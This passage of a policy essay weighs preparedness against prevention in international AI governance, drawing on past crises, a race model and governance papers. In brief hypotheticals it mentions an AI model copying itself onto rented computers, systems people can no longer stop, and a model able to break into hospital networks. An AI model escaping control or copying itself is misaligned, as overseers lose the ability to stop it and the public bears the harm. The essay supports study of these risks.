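One explanation for the turn to preparedness is that prevention divides rivals, since each fears that a shared limit would help the other. The risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul never appeared, but officials could still rehearse responses to cyber-attacks together. The Singapore Consensus looks for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can cooperate without giving up much, and compares them to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. But its examples include risk thresholds and some ways of verifying commitments, which are tools of prevention. Rivals may therefore be able to cooperate more on prevention than their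 diplomats assume.

Another explanation is that capable models spread. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a company discovers in January that its new model can break into hospital networks, and keeps it off the market. A model with similar abilities could be free to download between April and the following January, with safeguards that users can remove. The company's restraint gives hospitals time to repair their systems before then, but any that need 18 months to replace their old computers would still be exposed.

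Governments also give up little sovereignty by preparing for crises, as long as each prepares at home and under its own control. The emergency platform restricted no technology and assigned no blame, yet governments stripped it down because somebody else would have decided when to activate it. In 1986, negotiators likewise kept the duty to warn of nuclear accidents but made joint planning optional.

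Finally, many preparations are useful in more than one kind of crisis. For example, a hospital might face four independent hazards (a flood, a cyber-attack, a heatwave and a grid failure), each with a 2% chance of cutting its power in a given year. A generator bought for the flood alone would be needed about once in 50 years. The chance that at least one of the four cuts the power is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8% a year, so a generator that helps with all of them would be needed about once in 13 years.

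General preparations, such as a generator or a tested list of emergency contacts, are also less likely than a stockpile of vaccines to lose support when people's concerns change. In 2026, a United Nations survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries for its *Global Risk Report* found that concern about AI had risen sharply, while concern about new pandemics had fallen more than concern about any other risk. But general preparations have limits, because pandemics and computer worms require some different defences, and critics of the emergency platform doubted that one instrument could suit every shock.

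Sovereignty is the explanation that best fits the whole record, from the Hyogo Framework to the G7. The spread of models is a stronger argument for preparedness, but it cannot explain why diplomats were already talking about preparedness and resilience in 2005. The usefulness of preparedness against many hazards is probably more a reason officials give finance ministries than a cause of the change.

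### Who bears the cost

Resilience can shift the burden from those who create a risk to those who suffer from it. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard, and 1,000 hospitals then spend $50,000 each on extra protection. Together the hospitals pay $50 million, five times what the developer saved, and those that can't afford the protection are mostly in poorer countries. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only some of the potential costs of their systems, which gives them little reason to invest in resilience. The G77 members who wanted those responsible for a shock to pay made much the same argument.

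Defenders of resilience can reply that others could pay for the preparations people make. Governments could make developers liable for harm or require them to carry insurance, and richer countries could finance preparations elsewhere. Disaster policy has models for this. The Pact for the Future encourages loans with clauses that adjust repayments after a disaster. In November 2026, UN agencies launched a scheme to secure more than $3 billion in risk financing for 75 million people by 2030, according to Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026).

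That is about $40 a person, and such promises have a poor record. Hoffman recalls that donors pledged in 2016 to send a quarter of humanitarian aid through local and national organisations by 2020. In recent years the share peaked at 4.5%, then fell by more than half. No comparable fund exists for AI harms, so for now the objection is largely correct.

### Whether resilience displaces prevention

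Critics of the emergency platform argued that managing the consequences of shocks leads the world to keep accepting the risk and eases the pressure to deal with causes. The same worry applies more strongly to AI, because developers can change their models.

The Singapore Consensus provides some of the best evidence for this objection. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives alone had not led companies to use them. On AI tools that produce fake nude images, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and adoption as the main obstacle. If companies skip filters that already work, prevention fails for lack of effort, and teaching teenagers to cope with the images is a poor substitute.

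Researchers reply that resilience adds to technical safeguards rather than replacing them. The safety report presents it this way, and three of the four parts of the Singapore Consensus still deal with assessing, building and controlling AI systems. Resilience is needed as well because no safeguard works every time and models that are already public cannot be recalled.

The argument that preparedness and resilience add a second layer of protection is convincing for the two research documents. It is less convincing for the G7, whose leaders at Evian asked for discussions, shared information and good practices without any limit on dangerous models for these measures to add to.

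### Whether anyone can check

A promise to "strengthen resilience" is hard to break if it has no number attached, because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. Officials can put numbers on resilience when they want to, as they have with Sendai's indicators and the capital ratios of banks. The G7 leaders' own text includes a 90-day standard for oil stocks. A country that imports a million barrels a day needs 90 million barrels in storage to meet it, and inspectors can measure the tanks.

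Governments could do the same for AI. They might require hospitals to restore patient records from offline copies within 24 hours in an unannounced test, or power companies to install urgent patches within three days. Such figures can still mislead, as the health preparedness scores did before COVID-19, but an unannounced test is less likely to mislead because it shows whether people act.

Vagueness therefore seems to be a choice rather than a flaw in the idea. Precise targets would expose governments that miss them.

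### Harms that allow no recovery

Resilience usually means recovering from a disruption, which requires enough people and institutions to survive and make repairs. When a storm knocks out the power, for example, engineers repair the grid, and the next storm does less damage. This idea of resilience does not fit a virus that kills most of the population, or an AI system that people have permanently lost the ability to stop.

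Resilience includes catching disasters while they are small, which might stop some that would otherwise become unrecoverable. A cloud company that notices a model copying itself onto rented computers can cut it off while there are only a few copies, and early detection of a new virus could keep an outbreak to one city.

Preparedness and resilience work only if the early stage of a crisis is visible and slow enough for people to react, and nobody can guarantee that for AI systems more capable than today's. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that building resilience benefits from trial and error, but that there are few opportunities for it. They want governments and companies to treat the cyber threats that followed Claude Mythos Preview as practice for later generations of AI.

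This is good advice for dangers that arrive in stages, when people can learn from each failure before a larger one follows. If recovery from the first serious failure could be impossible, the lessons would come too late, and the case for limits before a model is built or released is much stronger.

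## When crises led to agreements and when they did not

Governments find it hardest to agree on limits that apply before anyone is harmed. They have mostly written rules after a shock, although some shocks led to treaties within months and others to almost nothing. The table below shows the number of months between a shock becoming widely known and the first text in which governments agreed on new rules, a new body or a lasting plan of work. It leaves out summit statements of goodwill and purely procedural changes.

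| Shock | Months to first agreement | Binding? | Draft ready? | Institution ready? | All major powers harmed? | Cause agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None | – | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | 20 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| SARS, February 2003 | 27 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
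| Indian Ocean tsunami, December 2004 | 1 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | 7 (new board), 27 (bank rules) | Only through national law | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | 6 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 46 (mostly older norms) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
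| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1 (information sharing) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, especially those marked "partly". For example, fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe but did almost no harm to the United States.

Chernobyl is the only one of the ten shocks that led to a binding treaty within a year. The other quick agreements were all voluntary, and the other binding ones took between 20 and 53 months, enough time for AI companies to release several generations of models.

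### Chatham House's argument

In the March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern. They blame the deadlock over global rules on the incentives of the countries and companies involved, so they doubt that better-designed summits would help much. They think a crisis might help more, because it leaves less time for decisions and weakens vetoes.

In their reading of history, crises often produce rules, but the quality of those rules depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand, so they do not expect a crisis alone to produce good ones. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement that governments and companies reach before a crisis.

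The paper draws on published research, interviews with crisis experts in 2025 and three case studies. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for their different scale and the different responses to them: heavy government intervention in 2008, informal networks of specialists after WannaCry, and improvisation during COVID-19. They cite Chernobyl several times but do not study it in the same depth. From the cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules under four conditions:

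- people can frame the problem clearly and undeniably
- it harms all the major powers equally
- it falls in a field where technical experts already have legitimacy
- institutions or other ways of coordinating already exist.

This list changes during the paper. An earlier version includes aligned incentives, and another includes concentrated authority, meaning that a few officials can briefly decide without the usual vetoes, but the final list of four includes neither. A list that can change this easily is easier to fit to cases whose outcome is already known.

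### How well the conditions fit

Every shock in the table had an institution or forum ready, including Three Mile Island, which led to no agreement, so having one can't explain why the results differed. Wilkinson and colleagues write that WannaCry changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. But a UN expert group was already negotiating when the worm struck, with agreed norms to work from. They also say that WHO was too weak to lead on COVID-19, but it had dealt with SARS under rules that gave it even less authority. In hindsight, it is easy to judge whether an institution was ready by whether a deal followed.

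Institutions may still be necessary. Nobody can tell from these ten shocks, because none of them happened without one.

Shared harm explains the outcomes less well. Only the financial crisis and COVID-19 harmed all the major powers, and Wilkinson and colleagues count the first as a success and the second as a failure. The Exxon Valdez spill polluted only one country's coast but still led to a treaty. Whether governments fear they could be next seems to matter more. Any coastal state with tanker traffic could imagine a spill of its own, and a clean-up plan gave no state an advantage over its rivals. An AI accident in a single country might therefore lead to an agreement if other governments expected the same to happen to them and the remedy gave no country an advantage.

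Trusted experts were important in 1986 and 2008, but WannaCry fits this pattern less well. Wilkinson and colleagues name cybersecurity as one of the fields whose experts have established legitimacy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then newly founded, was trusted enough to coordinate the domestic response. Expertise made little difference at the UN, because the dispute there was about law and technical analysis of the malware could not settle it. The financial case is also complicated, because many of the regulators who gained power after 2008 had failed to foresee the crisis.

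Framing is the hardest condition to test. The paper's examples of a clear problem include economic harm and loss of life, and COVID-19 caused both on an enormous scale. British ministers framed the pandemic as a security threat, which freed up resources at home but did not make governments share vaccines. If "clear framing" means that everyone came to see the problem in the same way, it means almost the same thing as success.

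Agreement on the cause of a crisis fits the pattern in the table best, since the two crises with disputed causes, WannaCry and COVID-19, also had the slowest results. But these are only two cases, and the dispute over the coronavirus's origin probably explains less of the delay than it seems to, because the main obstacles in the later negotiations were money, fairness and access to vaccines.

The final list omits the cost of the remedy, which may explain more than any of the four conditions. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima both reached the top of the international severity scale and had an undisputed source, and the same agency handled the diplomacy after each. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments were asked to warn one another, which costs very little. After Fukushima in 2011, Switzerland wanted them to improve old reactors, which could cost billions, and they settled for a voluntary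 declaration. Cost was not the only difference, because Chernobyl also did much more harm across borders. The bank rules of 2010 were expensive too, but governments let banks spread the cost over nearly a decade.

A blog study of "warning shots" comes closer to this explanation. AI researchers use the term for an event that makes an extreme future danger seem real but falls short of a global catastrophe. The study compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, among others. Its conditions overlap with Chatham House's but also include solutions that governments can adopt quickly and aligned political interests.

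It also traces how the response to one shock shaped the response to the next. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance, which put peer pressure on operators. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the idea by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The entry "None" in the first row of the table therefore slightly understates the effect of Three Mile Island, which led to no treaty but provided a model for later use.

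### Why a warning shot may not slow a race

Even a shock that meets all these conditions could leave rivals with the same reasons to hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes the whole prize. If the system goes badly wrong, both sides suffer equally. In the simplest version, the expected payoffs are:

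Going first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second = −(1 − *π*)*D*

Here *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *V* is the prize, *D* is the damage to each side if it is not, and *I* is the cost of the investment. Suppose that *π* is 0.6, *V* is 100 and *I* is 10. A frightening accident then convinces both sides that *D* is 500 instead of 200:

| | Before the accident (*D* = 200) | After it (*D* = 500) |
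|---|---|---|
| Going first | 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 | 60 − 200 − 10 = −150 |
| Coming second | −80 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 50 | 50 |

Going first has a negative expected payoff in both columns, but that payoff is always 50 higher than the payoff for coming second, because the damage term is the same in both and cancels out. Tan adds that a warning shot could even speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's.

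The result depends on at least one side deploying. If neither does, and neither has spent the money yet, each gets 0. That is better than −30 and much better than −150, so the accident makes an agreement more valuable to both sides, even though it gives neither a reason to hold back alone. Tan also cites a model from the research institute RAND, covering the period before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

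Tan accepts that a severe enough warning shot could work by leading governments to change the payoffs. They could make the first to deploy liable for harm or make the winner share the prize. An equal split would remove the advantage of going first. This is compatible with Chatham House's argument, but negotiators would need to have more ready, because a text that only expresses shared alarm would leave the 50-point advantage in place.

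### Agreements without a disaster

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) goes further than Chatham House and writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". He cites the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The last example is rather weak, since the IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, and many other causes could have contributed.

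Chesterman's own example of swift action, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, did not need a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for about a decade, but governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

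Measurements of the ozone hole made the danger vivid, and in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed on actual cuts to the gases responsible, without waiting for a wave of deaths. By then they had a UN agency to host the talks, and the chemical company DuPont had come to support regulation because it expected to profit from substitutes. The treaty also let governments start with modest cuts and tighten them later. They have since phased out about 98% of the gases compared with 1990.

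During the Cold War, countries agreed on treaties for Antarctica and outer space without an accident in either place forcing them to act. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military activity on the continent and lets members inspect one another's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Fear of nuclear war helped, and neither superpower had to give up much that it already had.

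That advantage fades with time. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980: governments can easily control a technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it has become hard to control. AI has probably passed the stage when control is easy. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026.

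States can also reach agreements late in a race, if the race itself becomes a burden. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht uses the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost, and paused only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht concludes that clever treaty design can't replace aligned interests, and that working out global AI rules in advance is nearly hopeless.

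He expects many narrow deals instead, each in reaction to a specific problem, such as AI-designed pathogens, the spread of dangerous models to rogue actors or an arms race that costs too much. His closest precedent is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country. The United States, China and Russia all supported it, but it didn't last.

The naval treaty supports Chatham House's pessimism about voluntary restraint but not its emphasis on crises, because a strained budget led to the agreement without a disaster. A slump in AI investment could conceivably lead to an agreement on AI in the same way.

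Governments have also built AI institutions without waiting for a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the national institutes and their international network, which followed the experts' warnings of 2023, as a sign that fear of losing control already drives policy. That reading is fair but limited, because these bodies mostly study risks, and no country had to accept limits on its own companies to found them.

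### What case studies cannot show

The Chatham House paper suggests that rapid progress may need a crisis. Its three case studies are all crises, so they cannot show whether progress also happens without one. The agreements on Antarctica, outer space and ozone are evidence against any strict version of the claim. They are compatible with the paper's more careful wording, which says that lasting rules "rarely" come from foresight alone.

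Choosing cases by their outcome can also distort a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes re-examined three respected studies in comparative politics using cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three. Selecting famous crises risks the same mistake, because a crisis becomes famous partly through what followed it.

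An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose that 10 out of 200 serious cross-border accidents led to an agreement, and that an international institution already existed in 9 of those 10 cases, which makes institutions look decisive. If one also existed in 171 of the 190 accidents that led to no agreement, the share is 90% in both groups, and an agreement was equally likely with or without an institution. Nobody has compiled a list of the technology accidents that led to no agreement, and the table above includes only one such case, marked "none".

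Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the worst of this selection bias by including COVID-19, which they regard as a failure. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, also cautions that critics often talk past one another because they disagree about the right frame of comparison. WannaCry may look like a turning point for national defences when compared with other cyber-attacks, but like a missed opportunity when compared with Chernobyl.

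The time between a crisis and an agreement can also mislead, because work on the agreement may have started earlier. Governments were already revising the health regulations before SARS, and the UN had already scheduled its disaster conference when the tsunami struck, so the "1 month" in the table is little evidence of how fast governments can write a plan from nothing. SARS probably did speed up the revision, but that is much weaker evidence that crises lead to agreements than a new agreement nobody had been working on would be.

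The closest thing to a proper test concerns domestic politics. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* examined how members of the US Congress voted on new risk laws after five disasters: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. On average, representatives became less likely to vote for the related bills, the opposite of what would be expected if disasters won over doubters.

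This suggests that disasters influence legislation more by changing what lawmakers vote on than by changing their minds. A shock can bring to a vote a strict bill that would otherwise have died in committee, and a strict bill attracts more opposition. If so, disasters are less likely to produce agreement in a forum like the G20, where a single unpersuaded government can block a text.

Scholars who study particular disasters sometimes complain that their colleagues attribute too much to background conditions. Matejova's *Silver Linings* treats environmental disasters as turning points that expose failed institutions and push their development down an unplanned path. If that is right, preparation has limits, because the rules adopted after a disaster may not be the ones anyone had prepared.

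### Objections to relying on a crisis for AI rules

Leaders who make a deal in a panic may make a bad one. Leicht cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders there set aside expert advice that conflicted with the public's desire to punish Germany. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, argues that the chance of rational decisions usually falls to zero once everyone is talking about an issue. He was objecting to calls to slow AI development, so he evidently fears rules that are too strict. Rules written in haste can just as easily be too weak, or aimed at the last accident.

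Drafting an agreement before a crisis helps because tired leaders can amend a text more safely than they can write a new one. But drafts go out of date. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer law. Once AI became a political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had settled, and the law almost failed. Any draft AI treaty prepared in advance will therefore need frequent revision.

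Another objection is that many countries have no part in the drafting. According to Chesterman, who worked for the UN body that published the figures, the UN found in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none. A crisis would make this worse if leaders called only the governments they already trusted. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that this could repeat the exclusion of poorer countries after 2008.

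Drafting an agreement before a crisis at least gives outsiders time to object, provided the drafting is open to them. Many countries can still finish a text quickly after a crisis if much of it already exists, as they did after Chernobyl.

Blame could be harder to establish for AI incidents than it was for reactor accidents. If an AI system shut down a power grid, the fault might lie with the model, the company that installed it or a hacker who manipulated it, and rival governments would each prefer a different answer. Negotiators can avoid some of these disputes by requiring warnings regardless of fault and choosing investigators in advance. But investigators need access, and a government under suspicion has strong reasons to refuse it.

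Preparation cannot fully answer the objection that the first serious disaster might be irreversible. Tan notes that a fine payable after an existential catastrophe deters nobody, since no court would survive to collect it. The proposed solution is for developers to deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. This rule would have to be in force before the crisis.

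Waiting for a crisis can also make an agreement harder to enforce, even if no disaster happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a halt that governments could put into effect as soon as they had the political will. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. It also warns that some advances would make reliable monitoring impossible. For instance, if somebody found a way to train a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary computers, a treaty that relied on finding large data centres would be useless by the time a crisis created support for it.

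Governments could use a prepared text whenever their interests shift, as they did over battleships in 1922, without waiting for a crisis. There was some demand for this in September 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that the world had governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now govern AI too. A week later, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls but said the situation needed practical solutions.
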